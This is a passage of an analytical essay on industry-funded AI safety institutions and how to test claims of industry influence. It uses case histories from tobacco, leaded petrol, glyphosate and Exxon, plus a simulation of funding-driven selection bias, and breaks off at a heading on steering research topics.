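# Industry-funded institutions in AI safety and how to detect their influence

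## What industry-funded institutions do and what must be shown

Some of the companies that build the most capable AI models also fund institutions that study the dangers of those models. The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit founded in 2023, runs on fees from its member firms and has a board of their representatives, according to its *Our mission* page. It also manages a research fund of more than $10 million, and its *AI Safety Fund* page lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists as donors.

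Industries under criticism have often set up their own institutions, and the tobacco companies' research councils are the best-known precedent. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) explains why a technology company might fund outside academics. Readers may discount what the company's own staff write about its products, while academic work it supports looks more legitimate and the company keeps some control over what is studied. Researchers disagree about whether AI companies' forums, grants and pledges work this way. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) argues that the companies' control of narrative and regulation threatens the rule of law. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues) is more guarded, treating industry participation as an important part of policymaking that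 can still end with private interests steering the rules. "Influence" has several meanings in this debate, and each kind of influence needs its own proof.

### Four terms

Legitimacy infrastructure means the research programmes, forums, standards, think tanks and pledges that lead others to accept an industry's practices as responsible, whether or not anyone built them for that purpose. For example, a forum whose founders wanted only safer models still counts if officials trust a company more because it is a member.

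A conflict of interest exists when someone whose job is to judge impartially also has a stake, such as a salary, shares or a hoped-for grant, that could sway the judgement. Having one is not misconduct, and people who have one can still judge well, but readers need to know about it. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, an article advising governments on how to regulate AI, had seventeen authors. According to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), five of them had undisclosed affiliations with for-profit companies; one was Meta's vice president of AI research, and others had co-founded AI firms that future rules might affect.

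Regulatory capture occurs when rules or regulators come to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. The economist George Stigler thought this was the normal case, with regulation as a rule "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit" (quoted in Dickinson, *Law Proofing the Future*, 2026). The Harvard scholars Daniel Carpenter and David Moss proposed a stricter definition because most people who allege capture make no rigorous causal case for it. Their definition, which Wallach sets out in a review of their book, requires that regulation turn away from the public interest consistently or repeatedly, and that it do so "by the intent and action of the industry itself". *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) describes capture more broadly, as often working through gaps in expertise, staff who move between regulator and industry,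 and the power to set the agenda, none of which requires corruption. An official who leans towards a company only because nobody else could explain the technology might count as captured on this broader account but not on Carpenter and Moss's, which requires intent by the industry.

"The public interest" is also hard to define. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests looking for it in the statutes that a legislature has passed and the courts have upheld, and treating capture as a matter of degree, from weak to strong. Statutes help less with a new technology, because the legislature may not have written the relevant one yet.

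A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company that carries no legal penalty of its own if broken. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, internal checks on those controls, outside audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the accord created no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it morally binding. In December 2026, several of the same companies signed ten principles for "responsible development", known as the Dumfries House Principles, according to *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (LaCasse).

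### The actors

The central actors are the frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. An industry forum is a membership body that these companies fund and govern together. Philanthropic funders are foundations and rich individuals who pay for safety research, sometimes through a fund that the companies also pay into. A donor's fortune may come from technology, so a philanthropic donor may still have a stake in the industry.

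Outside evaluators, some private and some government-run, test models they did not build. Britain's government evaluator is the AI Security Institute, whose *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) describes three years of testing and research in partnership with industry and says it does not seek to impose requirements on developers. Standards committees write technical rules that companies can adopt and regulators can later borrow. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google want to create one for AI, modelled on the American body that oversees brokers and investment firms, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). They plan to do so without government oversight and hope to launch by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

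Think tanks publish policy analysis and argue for positions. They also judge other bodies' work. For example, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, called a voluntary framework from the White House and leading AI companies "in many ways a positive step" that left other questions unanswered.

A practice can pass from one of these institutions to another. The Frontier Model Forum's stated tasks include identifying best practices and supporting the development of standards, and the AI Security Institute expects best practice to inform formal standards later. Dickinson warns that dominant firms often promote standards that mirror their own internal procedures, present them as best practice, and know that rivals with fewer resources will struggle to comply. One company's habit could then become a public requirement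 without any official having compared it with the alternatives.

### The four links

A full case for industry influence has four parts: the institution has a tie to industry, the support it received was selective or gave the funder control, its output or conduct changed, and others relied on the result.

| Link | Evidence that would establish it | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
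| A tie exists | Grant lists, tax filings, contracts, employment records, a declaration in the paper itself | An empty result from a search of high sensitivity (the share of real ties that a method finds); a tie that ended long before the work began |
| Support was selective or came with control | Contract terms that let the funder approve designs or block publication; grants that went only to people whose approach already suited the funder | A working firewall, meaning an arrangement that stops the funder from choosing, altering or blocking the work; successful and rejected applicants with similar views |
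| Output or conduct changed | Conclusions that differ from those of unfunded studies of the same question; a move to new topics once the money arrived; a company that acts differently after a pledge | No difference between studies with matching questions and methods; a difference that was there before the money |
| Others relied on the result | A rule, standard or court decision that rests on the work and would have come out differently without it | Officials who cited the work and changed nothing; independent evidence that already pointed the same way |

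A funding tie is usually the easiest link to document, but it proves little on its own. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, built the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions that measure whether an AI model can give practical help when virus research goes wrong. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) presents the test as the work of an AI Safety Fund grantee, so money from developers helped to pay for a test of their own products. Judging by funding alone would put the test in the same category as a tobacco-funded study that cleared tobacco, even though a high score on the test is bad news for the company whose model earns it.

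One grant that produced an awkward result for the fund's donors does not clear the fund either, because a funder can leave every result alone and still decide which dangers get tested. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that corporate AI research tends to focus more on work done before a model's release, such as alignment and testing, than on problems that appear in use, such as bias. If company grants pulled outside researchers the same way, that would be an agenda effect, meaning a shift in which questions people study rather than in what they conclude. The virology test cannot show whether this happened. Finding out would require the whole list of grants, and preferably the rejected applications too.

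Evidence of control tends to be in the terms of a collaboration. When Meta opened its data to academics for research on the 2020 American election, the two academic leads already had ties to the company. They could choose their own team, but only from people who had worked with Meta on an earlier data-sharing project, and Meta had to approve every experimental design. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that the outside observer assigned to monitor the process called it "independence by permission". These facts are strong evidence of selection and control, but they do not show that any finding would have been different under other terms.

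To show that output changed, investigators need a comparison. The best-developed ones come from medicine and nutrition. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025), a paper on language technology research, cites an analysis of nutrition studies in which work funded entirely by industry was seven times as likely as work without industry money to reach favourable rather than unfavourable conclusions. Such a gap is called a funding effect. It could arise because the money influenced the conclusions, because companies picked sympathetic scientists, or because they funded the questions most likely to produce favourable results.

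Accusers take reliance for granted more often than any other link. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined the sources cited in 2,664 substantive public comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI from American regulators. For a given length, business comments contained less evidence than others, the opposite of what we would expect if companies were swamping regulators with technical literature. Universities, government bodies and civil society groups supplied more research and legal sources. The paper concludes that the evidence gives little support to the idea that public comments alone let industry capture the flow of information.

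The word "alone" matters because the data don't cover private meetings, and the researchers excluded reports attached to comments. Attaching a report is one obvious way for a company to show an official its own study.

A regulator may cite a comment without relying on it. Tran and colleagues describe a study by Love of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, which found that in roughly two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, the binding text did not change. Love's explanation is that agencies acknowledge comments partly to build a record that will stand up in court. Nor does a rule that pleases industry show that industry wrote it, since the regulator may have reached industry's preferred answer because the evidence pointed there. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, describe several generations of research that rest on partial correlations and report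 that scholars still have substantial difficulty demonstrating capture.

### Intent, effect and error

People often make three claims at once: that a company intended its money to influence people, that the money did influence them, and that the resulting work is wrong. Each claim can be true without the others.

The best evidence of a funder's intent is internal, such as memos, budgets, minutes and testimony. A company can fund an institution in the hope of favorable findings and not get them.

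Showing an effect requires comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise, and an effect can occur without any scheme. Dickinson gives the example of California's 2018 consumer privacy law. Legislators hurried it through to head off a ballot initiative and relied on language and guidance from lobbyists and industry insiders. The resulting law had vague definitions and exceptions that favoured the industry. Dickinson does not think anyone acted in bad faith, since businesses pressed their interests, as they normally do, and legislators took advice to avoid writing a disastrous law. He adds that the law did meaningfully expand users' rights.

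Proving that a company influenced a study does not show that the study is wrong, which people can only settle by checking the work. Bak-Coleman and colleagues list studies in which Meta reported that Facebook helps people cope with grief, improves longevity and gets voters to the polls. They say each finding may well be true. But a company that publishes the benefits and withholds the harms can mislead people without publishing anything false, so a critic who finds no mistakes has not ruled out influence.

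Influence might even improve policy. *Regulatory capture and quality* models an industry that spends money to shift a policymaker's preferences. Some of that spending only shifts preferences, but some also produces information that reduces uncertainty about which policy is best. The prospect of winning the policymaker over gives the industry a reason to produce more of this information, so complete immunity from capture is generally not best. This result comes from a model, not from measurements of a real agency, but it does show that evidence that industry moved the regulator is not enough to establish that the regulation got worse.

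### Innocent explanations and what they predict

Companies fund and staff safety institutions for reasons unrelated to buying approval. Three of these reasons come up often, and each predicts something an investigator can look for.

One explanation for ties between companies and researchers is that the companies hold the expertise and the data. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* puts industry's share of notable AI models in 2024 at 90 percent, and notes that Google spent about $1.5 billion on its DeepMind laboratory in 2021, as much as the American government allocated to all non-defence academic AI research. If the need for access fully explains the ties, they should be most common where the work requires unreleased models, private data or very large computing budgets, and less common where public material is enough. Funded and unfunded teams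 with the same access should also reach the same conclusions. Company funding for policy papers that need no special access would count against this explanation, as would a habit of refusing access to critics. Bak-Coleman and colleagues accept that collaboration gives academics data they could not otherwise get, and they do not ask for a complete separation. They object that whoever holds the data also decides who may use it, and the need for access doesn't by itself justify that arrangement.

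Another explanation is that companies fund people who already agreed with them. If so, a researcher's methods and conclusions should look much the same before and after the grant, and grantees should have differed from their colleagues from the start. Part of that difference may be self-selection, since the people who apply for company money are unlikely to be a random sample of the field. When the funder does the choosing, it is called industrial selection. This doesn't corrupt individual researchers, because it doesn't change their views, but the field can still drift because people with grants publish more, rise faster and later referee other researchers' papers.

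The last explanation is that the companies want real safety. Many of the dangers that the Frontier Model Forum works on, including biological and chemical weapons, are ones where a developer and the public want nearly the same thing, since no company gains from an epidemic that its model helped to start. Funding research on those dangers is therefore about equally consistent with sincere concern and with reputation-building. Better evidence comes from situations where safety conflicts with a company's other interests. A sincere funder should publish results that hurt it, delay a product when its own tests warrant it, and accept checks that it does not control. The White House accord offers such a test because its text allows that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. If signatories backed such a law, including penalties, their behavior would fit this explanation. If they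 instead argued that the accord made a law unnecessary, the explanation would become much less plausible.

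## What company archives show about tobacco, chemicals and oil

Outsiders usually have to guess a funder's motives from its behavior. In a few industries, lawsuits and leaks have made internal company files public, so researchers can compare a research body's stated purpose with what its funders wanted. Tobacco has the largest archive of this kind. Bero's *Tobacco industry manipulation of research* describes how whistleblowers circulated internal papers in the mid-1990s and how settlements with Minnesota and then with 46 states released millions more documents. The record on pesticides and oil is thinner, and people still argue about what it proves.

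### Tobacco's research councils

In December 1953 the heads of the largest American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to decide how to respond to the growing evidence that smoking causes lung cancer. They brought in John Hill, head of the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, Hill convinced them to support science rather than shun it, because funding research could amplify sceptics and keep a controversy going.

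On January 4, 1954, tobacco companies ran a full-page advertisement, the "Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", in more than 400 newspapers. In it, they called people's health a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business" and announced a Tobacco Industry Research Committee, to be led by a respected scientist and advised by a board of outside scientists. The committee became the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964.

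The tobacco companies kept part of their promise. The first scientific director, Clarence Cook Little, was a geneticist who had led the forerunner of the American Cancer Society, and his advisory board of working scientists reviewed applications from university researchers. Most of the grants paid for basic biology, such as cancer genetics or immunology, and comparatively few tested what cigarettes do to people. A grantee could therefore do excellent work for years without studying the question the advertisement had promised to answer.

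The Council also had "special projects", which the companies' lawyers picked and which bypassed the advisory board. These were meant to produce evidence and expert witnesses for lawsuits and congressional hearings. Law firms acting for the companies also paid for research directly. Bero names two, Covington and Burling, and Jacob and Medinger, and lists topics including genetic factors in lung disease, the effects of stress, and low-protein diets. Each topic pointed to a cause of illness other than smoking.

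Using lawyers also helped companies because legal privilege could keep damaging results out of court. At Brown & Williamson, a subsidiary of British American Tobacco, lawyers devised ways to screen scientific reports from sister companies. In 1986 the company's counsel, J. K. Wells, advised that the parent company should "cease producing information in Canada, Germany, Brazil and other places" that would help plaintiffs.

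The companies repeated the pattern when second-hand smoke became the issue. In 1988 three of them founded the Center for Indoor Air Research, whose name does not mention tobacco. *Tobacco Industry Efforts to Respond to Smoke-Free Policies in Multi-Unit Housing* lists grants from the Center that it classes as research on second-hand smoke in the home. The first seven total about $2.9 million. Only two have titles that mention smoking or tobacco smoke, and they account for about $723,000, a quarter of the money. The other five concern charcoal smoke, allergies, the genetics of asthma and similar subjects. Titles are a crude guide, because an asthma study may well record whether the parents smoke, and seven grants are a small sample. But an outsider with a list of the grants could have made this calculation in the 1990s.

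The 16 Cities Study, which compared people's exposure to second-hand smoke at work and at home, is the best example of industry involvement changing a study's conclusions. *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study* found that the sponsors had designed it to forestall rules on workplace smoking, and that no publication clearly disclosed how far the company R.J. Reynolds had taken part in the design and execution. The analysis pooled workplaces that restricted smoking with workplaces that did not. This lowered the workplace figure and allowed the industry to argue that offices were a minor source of exposure compared with homes. When critics separated the two kinds of workplace, the same data showed significant exposure, so the conclusions differed only because of how the data were presented.

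The archive establishes the tie and the control beyond reasonable dispute, and it shows that particular studies and the choice of topics changed as a result. It is harder to establish that anyone relied on the research. The American Surgeon General reported in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer, ten years after the committee opened, so the committee had not prevented the official finding. Bero thinks the volume of industry comments probably delayed a 1992 government assessment of second-hand smoke. According to *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda of the National Institute*, the National Cancer Institute invited tobacco representatives onto the committee planning a less hazardous cigarette, on the assumption that manufacturers wanted one and had expertise the institute lacked. Nobody has worked out how many years the research bodies delayed regulation, as distinct from the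 effects of lobbying, advertising and the addictiveness of the product.

The archive covers companies' voluntary commitments as well as their research. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* describes a 1989 planning document, written for a major company based in Britain, which shows the industry knew its voluntary agreements on labelling and marketing did not work. The companies promoted them anyway, partly to prevent binding rules and partly to gain credibility with governments.

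American authorities eventually treated the research bodies as part of the wrongdoing. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community* reports that the 1998 settlement dissolved the Council, the Center and the industry's trade association, the Tobacco Institute, and that a 2006 court ruling barred the companies from recreating them in form or function. In that ruling, Judge Gladys Kessler found that the major cigarette companies had formed a continuing illegal "enterprise", according to *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report*.

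### Leaded petrol and the single laboratory

Secrecy mattered much less with leaded petrol. General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey formed the Ethyl Corporation in 1924 to sell tetraethyl lead, an additive that stops engines knocking. That autumn five workers died of lead poisoning at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey. A committee appointed by the Surgeon General reported in 1926 that it saw no good grounds for a ban. It urged the government to keep studying the risk, but Congress never funded the research and the industry paid for it instead.

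The money went largely to Robert Kehoe, a physician at the University of Cincinnati and Ethyl's medical adviser. He directed the university's Kettering Laboratory, which Ethyl, General Motors and DuPont supported, and for about forty years he was the leading American authority on lead. Kehoe argued that lead occurs naturally in the body, that people excrete about as much as they absorb, and that it does no harm below a certain concentration in the blood. Anyone who wanted restrictions therefore had to present proven cases of poisoning from petrol fumes.

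Kehoe's argument depended largely on his choice of comparison group. He measured lead in villagers in rural Mexico, who lived far from traffic, and treated the levels he found as natural. But the villagers cooked in and ate from lead-glazed pottery. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that Kehoe had confused typical levels of lead with natural ones, and estimated that Americans carried roughly a hundred times the natural amount.

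The tie was public, and the laboratory's sponsors had considerable control because they could comment on manuscripts before publication. It is less clear that their money changed Kehoe's conclusions. He held the same view for decades and may have believed it, and Patterson's methods, as well as his funding, could explain why he disagreed. The case is stronger evidence that a sincere scientist with one generous sponsor and no funded rivals can mislead a government about as effectively as a dishonest one. When Ethyl asked in 1959 to put more lead in each gallon of gasoline, the Public Health Service had hardly any evidence except Kehoe's, and it did not object.

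### The glyphosate review

Glyphosate is the weedkiller that Monsanto sold as Roundup. In 2000 the journal *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* published a review by Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro, none of whom worked for Monsanto, which concluded that Roundup posed no health risk to humans. In 2017 a lawsuit made Monsanto's emails public. In a 2015 email, an employee proposed that the company write a new paper itself and have outside scientists "edit & sign their names so to speak", adding that this was how it had handled the Williams review. The review was not retracted until 2025 (Retraction Watch, *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court*, 2025).

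An email from May 2000 is perhaps more revealing, because it was written at the time and in earnest. Lisa Drake, who worked in government affairs at Monsanto, praised the publication "by independent experts" and then credited it to seven Monsanto employees, who had spent three years on "data collection, writing, review and relationship building with the papers' authors". She expected it to become the standard reference on Roundup's safety and set out a plan to use it to defend the product worldwide. The New Lede's *Citing “serious ethical concerns,” journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study* (2025) prints these passages, along with a request for Roundup polo shirts for eight people who had worked on the papers.

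The journal withdrew the review in late 2025, after the researchers Alexander Kaurov and Naomi Oreskes asked it to. The journal's co-editor, Martin van den Berg, said the main reasons were that Monsanto employees had apparently helped write the article without being named as authors, and that its conclusions about cancer relied solely on unpublished Monsanto studies although other research existed. His notice also said the authors may have received undisclosed payment from Monsanto, according to the food-policy scholar Marion Nestle (2026).

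Sixty-six scientists want the retraction reversed. In *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*, Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues (2026) object that the notice identifies no scientific error. They say the missing studies belonged to Monsanto's competitors, so Williams, Kroes and Munro could not have seen them, and that the article disclosed this limit. Later reviewers who had all the data reached conclusions similar to the article's. Williams's college looked into the ghostwriting claim in 2017 and found no evidence for it. Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, adds that the authors thanked Monsanto's scientists by name in the original article.

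The argument from later reviews would be decisive if those reviews were independent, and some are. The European Food Safety Authority and several other regulators made their own assessments. Two of the supporting papers are weaker evidence. The first is a 2015 review led by Helmut Greim, which had a Monsanto employee among its named authors. Its publisher is now investigating it, along with a 2013 paper by Larry Kier and David Kirkland, according to Retraction Watch's *Publisher investigating two more papers on glyphosate safety over ghostwriting claims* (2026). Kirkland and one of Greim's co-authors stand by the papers. The second is a 2016 review led by Williams himself. In 2018, three of his glyphosate papers received expressions of concern and long corrections for not fully disclosing Monsanto's role. Greim also signed the protest. He is not among the ten signatories who declared a glyphosate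 interest, but the declarations go back only five years.

The critics of glyphosate have interests too. Borgert and colleagues point out that the Rockefeller Family Fund, which they connect with litigation against industry, paid for Kaurov and Oreskes's paper. A third critic, Jason MacLean, has served as an expert witness for people suing over Roundup. Not every obstacle to publication has favoured the critics of industry. Hengstler, who had signed the protest, writes in *Publisher intervention in editorial decision-making* (2026) that his journal accepted it and two outside reviewers then recommended it, but that the publisher, Springer Nature, refused to print it, citing legal advice.

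A single email is not enough to characterize the whole Monsanto archive. *The "Monsanto papers" and the nature of ghostwriting and related practices* (2023) examined three review articles and a five-article journal supplement for which detailed company emails are available. It found only two clear cases of ghostwriting, where people not named as authors drafted the manuscript, and no outside author who had contributed too little to be listed. Except for the supplement, the articles met their journals' disclosure rules. More often, Monsanto managed the content in less obvious ways, and the author lists overstated the outsiders' responsibility for the work. An investigator who looks only for forged authorship, or only for broken disclosure rules, will miss most of this influence.

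The tie to the company is certain, and the emails are strong evidence that it controlled the 2000 review. They don't show what Williams, Kroes and Munro would have written on their own, which may have been much the same, since independent regulators have mostly agreed with them. The World Health Organization's cancer agency did not, and classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans" in 2015. How much regulators relied on the review is disputed. Kaurov and Oreskes, writing in Undark (2025), put it in the top 0.1 percent of academic work on glyphosate by citations, and according to the retraction notice, as quoted by Nestle, it had "a significant impact on regulatory decision-making". The US Environmental Protection Agency had cited the paper but told The New Lede that it never relied on the paper in any regulatory conclusion. European officials said in 2017 that ghostwriting would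 not have altered their assessment.

### Oil companies and the climate

American companies and trade associations in oil, coal, cars and electricity set up the Global Climate Coalition in 1989. It opposed mandatory cuts in greenhouse gases and told the public that scientists did not yet understand the human role in warming. But in a 1995 draft of a primer for members, its own technical advisers wrote that the scientific basis for the greenhouse effect, and for the potential impact of human emissions, "is well established and cannot be denied". The draft also explained why the leading contrarian theories were unconvincing. The coalition cut that explanation from the version it circulated, and the draft became public years later in a lawsuit over car emissions.

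In 1998 a group that included Exxon, Chevron, the American Petroleum Institute (the oil industry's trade association) and several policy groups drafted a communications plan that soon leaked to the press. The plan was to recruit and train scientists who were new to the climate debate, and one measure of success was whether ordinary citizens came to recognise uncertainties in climate science. The draft is direct evidence of intent, but it does not show how much of the plan anyone carried out.

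In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes reviewed 32 internal Exxon documents and 72 peer-reviewed papers by company scientists. Twelve of these contained usable temperature projections, 16 in all, dating from 1977 to 2003. They compared each projection with the warming that followed and counted it as consistent with observations if the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference between forecast and observed warming included zero.

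By that test, 63 to 83 percent of the projections were accurate, depending on how they are counted. Ten of the sixteen individual projections passed, or 63 percent. Several projections shared a graph, and if each graph or table counts once, ten of twelve passed, or 83 percent. Adjusting for the difference between the greenhouse gas levels the scientists had assumed and the actual ones gives 75 percent on either count. Wide error bars make the test easier to pass, so Supran and colleagues also calculated a skill score, on which 100 percent is a perfect match and zero is no better than assuming that temperatures would stay the same. Exxon's projections averaged 67 percent and eighteen academic and government projections from 1970 to 2007 averaged 69 percent, so the company could predict warming about as well as academic and government scientists could.

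Meanwhile a 1988 internal memo set out a public strategy to "emphasize the uncertainty" in the science. The study sets the scientists' findings against what the company later told the public:

| Subject | Company scientists | Company in public |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of warming | 0.20°C per decade on average | In 1999 the chief executive called projections the product of "completely unproven climate models, or, more often, sheer speculation" |
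| When human-caused warming would become detectable | Around 2000, give or take five years | In 2004 the company stated that uncertainties still limited any objective measure of the human role |
| Global cooling | A 1977 briefing warned of a carbon dioxide "super-interglacial", hotter than any time in 150,000 years | A 2001 press release recalled that people in the 1970s "were concerned about global cooling" |
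| Carbon that humanity could still emit | 251 to 716 billion tonnes from 2015 to 2100, to hold warming to about 2°C | The study found no warning to investors or customers |

Exxon's executives contradicted research that the company's own scientists had published. Five of the twelve documents were published papers, and the projection with the highest skill score, 99 percent, came from a 1985 publication. The common summary that Exxon hid its research is therefore only partly right.

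The Exxon study therefore gives strong evidence about a company's honesty but little about funded science. The funding did not distort the research, which was good. The coalition's membership establishes its tie to industry, and the deleted passage shows that its managers altered what its experts had written. One document suggests that the government relied on the coalition. In talking points for a June 2001 meeting with the group, the State Department partly attributed President Bush's rejection of the Kyoto Protocol, the treaty that set limits on emissions, to the coalition's input. But the diplomats may have been flattering their visitors, and the Senate had already voted 95 to 0 in 1997 against joining a treaty on such terms.

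### What a biased set of cases can teach

Lawsuits large enough to open a company's archives need injured people, a rich defendant and lawyers who expect to win, so the archives come disproportionately from companies whose products did serious harm or were plausibly suspected of it. Bero notes that comparable internal records are not available for most corporate sectors. Researchers studying the chemical industry's Responsible Care code, defence-funded think tanks or gas-funded university centres have had to work mainly from public records. We can therefore learn from the archives how influence operates, but not how often industry-funded bodies exert it, so the archives give no basis for estimating the chance that an AI forum is another Council for Tobacco Research.

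The evidence from within each archive is also selective. Plaintiffs' lawyers publicise the emails that will anger a jury, while few people have a reason to look for a memo in which a manager tells colleagues to leave the outside scientists alone. But Brown & Williamson's lawyers worked hard to prevent the worst material from being created, which biases the record in the opposite direction.

Some industry-funded science was sound, as defenders of the funding point out. Bero reports a funding effect but no consistent link between industry sponsorship and poor methods. She also describes how the Environmental Protection Agency improved its 1992 assessment of second-hand smoke by revising it in response to valid industry criticisms. In *Defending legitimate epidemiologic research*, a researcher on passive smoking argues that his critics did not declare their own competing interests and were "purely"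 objecting to results they disliked. His complaint deserves an answer whatever the merits of his research, and it applies to the histories told here. Oreskes is an author of both the glyphosate analysis and the Exxon study, and the Rockefeller Family Fund also helped to pay for the work of Supran and colleagues. Readers can check this work as they would check industry-funded work, because the emails and graphs are public.

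However, sound methods don't solve the problem. The Council's grantees could do good genetics research, and Exxon's modellers could forecast well, while the companies told smokers and motorists that the question was still open.

### Traces an outsider could have seen

Most of the proof above stayed in company files for decades, but some signs were public at the time. Honest institutions can show any of these signs, so seeing one is a reason to look further but not enough to draw a conclusion.

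- **Timing and staff.** The Tobacco Industry Research Committee appeared within weeks of the companies hiring a public relations firm. In 1954 it took on as associate scientific director Robert Hockett, who had been the first scientific director of the sugar industry's research foundation.
- **Grants that avoid the stated question.** The Council promised to investigate smoking and health and paid mostly for basic biology.
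- **One source for a whole field.** For decades nearly all the American evidence that leaded petrol was safe led back to Kehoe's laboratory, which the sellers paid for.
- **Conclusions that rest on data nobody else can check.** The 2000 glyphosate review based its findings about cancer on unpublished Monsanto studies, and a reader could see as much from its references.
- **Acknowledgements that describe an author's work.** The same review thanked "key personnel at Monsanto who provided scientific support", without explaining what the support was.
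- **Complaints from other scientists.** A letter in 2002 questioned the independence of the journal that had published the review and mentioned Monsanto specifically, according to TerraDaily.
- **A record with no bad news.** Tobacco in Australia cites a 2017 count of tobacco papers in a toxicology journal. Of those with industry-affiliated authors, 76 percent reached conclusions that served the industry and none reached an unfavourable one.
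- **Company scientists and company advertisements that disagree.** From 1985 anyone could have compared Exxon's published climate models with what its executives said about climate models.

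## How funding can change a body of research without fraud

Drug trials that companies pay for are more likely than independent trials to favour the sponsor's product, yet they score at least as well on standard quality checks. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, infer that scientific misconduct does not produce the bias. Choices within a study, such as testing a drug against the wrong dose of its rival, explain part of it. A company can also influence a field without interfering in any study, by choosing whom to fund, steering people towards certain topics, publicising only the results it likes, controlling access to data, or hiring its critics.

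### Choosing whom to fund

In the late 1970s cardiologists disagreed about drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Irregular heartbeats set off most heart attacks, so some doctors expected the drugs to save lives. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard was cautious and judged the drugs by whether patients died, which takes years. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle measured whether the irregular beats stopped, which takes days or weeks.

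The drug companies funded both Morganroth and Winkle. According to Holman and Bruner's *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (2017), Morganroth held the same views before and after he received the money, and the companies didn't attack researchers who disagreed but paid for other people's work. When Winkle found a potential for deadly side effects and began testing more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. By the mid-1980s even researchers without company money were using the quick measure. In 1989 a large randomised trial, which several company-funded scientists helped to lead, showed that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. By then the drugs may have killed tens or even hundreds of thousands of people.

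Simple arithmetic shows how this kind of selection works. Suppose a product is harmful. Ten researchers use a method that detects the harm 80 percent of the time, ten use a method that detects it 20 percent of the time, and each publishes one study. A company then pays the researchers using the 20 percent method enough to triple their output.

| Situation | Harm reported with the 80% method | Harm reported with the 20% method | Share of all studies reporting harm |
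|---|---|---|---|
| No company money | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Company triples output of the 20% method | 8 of 10 | 6 of 30 | 14 of 40 (35%) |
| A new generation has learned from the most productive researchers | 4 of 5 | 9 of 45 | 13 of 50 (26%) |

Nobody changed a result. The last row shows what happens if all twenty researchers retire and newcomers take up each method in proportion to its output. Fifteen of the twenty then use the 20 percent method. If the company then withdrew its money, 7 of 20 studies would still report harm, or 35 percent, so the effect can outlast the funding.

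In this example, an investigator would find that 20 percent of funded studies and 80 percent of unfunded studies reported harm. The investigator could easily mistake this large difference for a sign of corruption, but it would disappear if they compared only studies that used the same method.

Holman and Bruner wanted to know whether selection is enough by itself, since the real cardiologists also had conflicts of interest. They built a simulation in which money cannot affect anyone's judgement. Twenty researchers choose between treatment A, which works 50 percent of the time, and treatment B, the company's drug, which works 45 percent of the time. Each round proceeds as follows:

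1. Each researcher runs between 50 and 100 trials of whichever treatment they currently think is better. Their methods differ, so the drug's apparent success rate for a given researcher comes from a normal distribution centred on 45 percent. The variance of that distribution measures how diverse the field's methods are.
2. Researchers update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, using their own results and those of the colleagues they are in touch with. The rule multiplies the odds on a hypothesis by how much more probable the results are if it is true than if it is false.
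3. The company funds anyone whose method makes the drug look better than it is by more than a set margin, for example three percentage points. Funding adds 20 or 100 trials per round.
4. With a probability of 2 percent, one researcher leaves. The replacement copies the method of an existing researcher, and the chance of copying any particular one equals that person's share of the field's total trials.

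With company funding, fewer researchers used the better treatment, and larger grants reduced the number further. The effect vanished when all researchers used the same method, because the company could no longer choose among them by method. Adding a public agency that funded the most productive researchers made the problem worse, because the company's grantees had become the most productive. Results improved considerably when the agency ignored company-paid trials in judging productivity.

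These results depend on some strong assumptions. The simulated researchers accept each other's findings without question and never discover that a method is misleading, whereas the cardiologists eventually did. Diversity of methods also made the field less reliable when there was no company, so the funder did not cause every wrong consensus in the simulation.

The company also knows in advance how each researcher's method will turn out, an assumption Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto consider unrealistic. In their version, the company starts without this knowledge, funds some of a hundred scientists, and becomes more likely to renew funding for those whose results were favourable. It could still pull the field towards the wrong answer, especially when methods varied widely. Adding a second funder that chose scientists at random weakened the effect. However, only funded scientists add evidence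 in this version, and the company can afford to fund everyone, so the model probably overstates the power a company would have in a field with many sources of money.

### Steering topics

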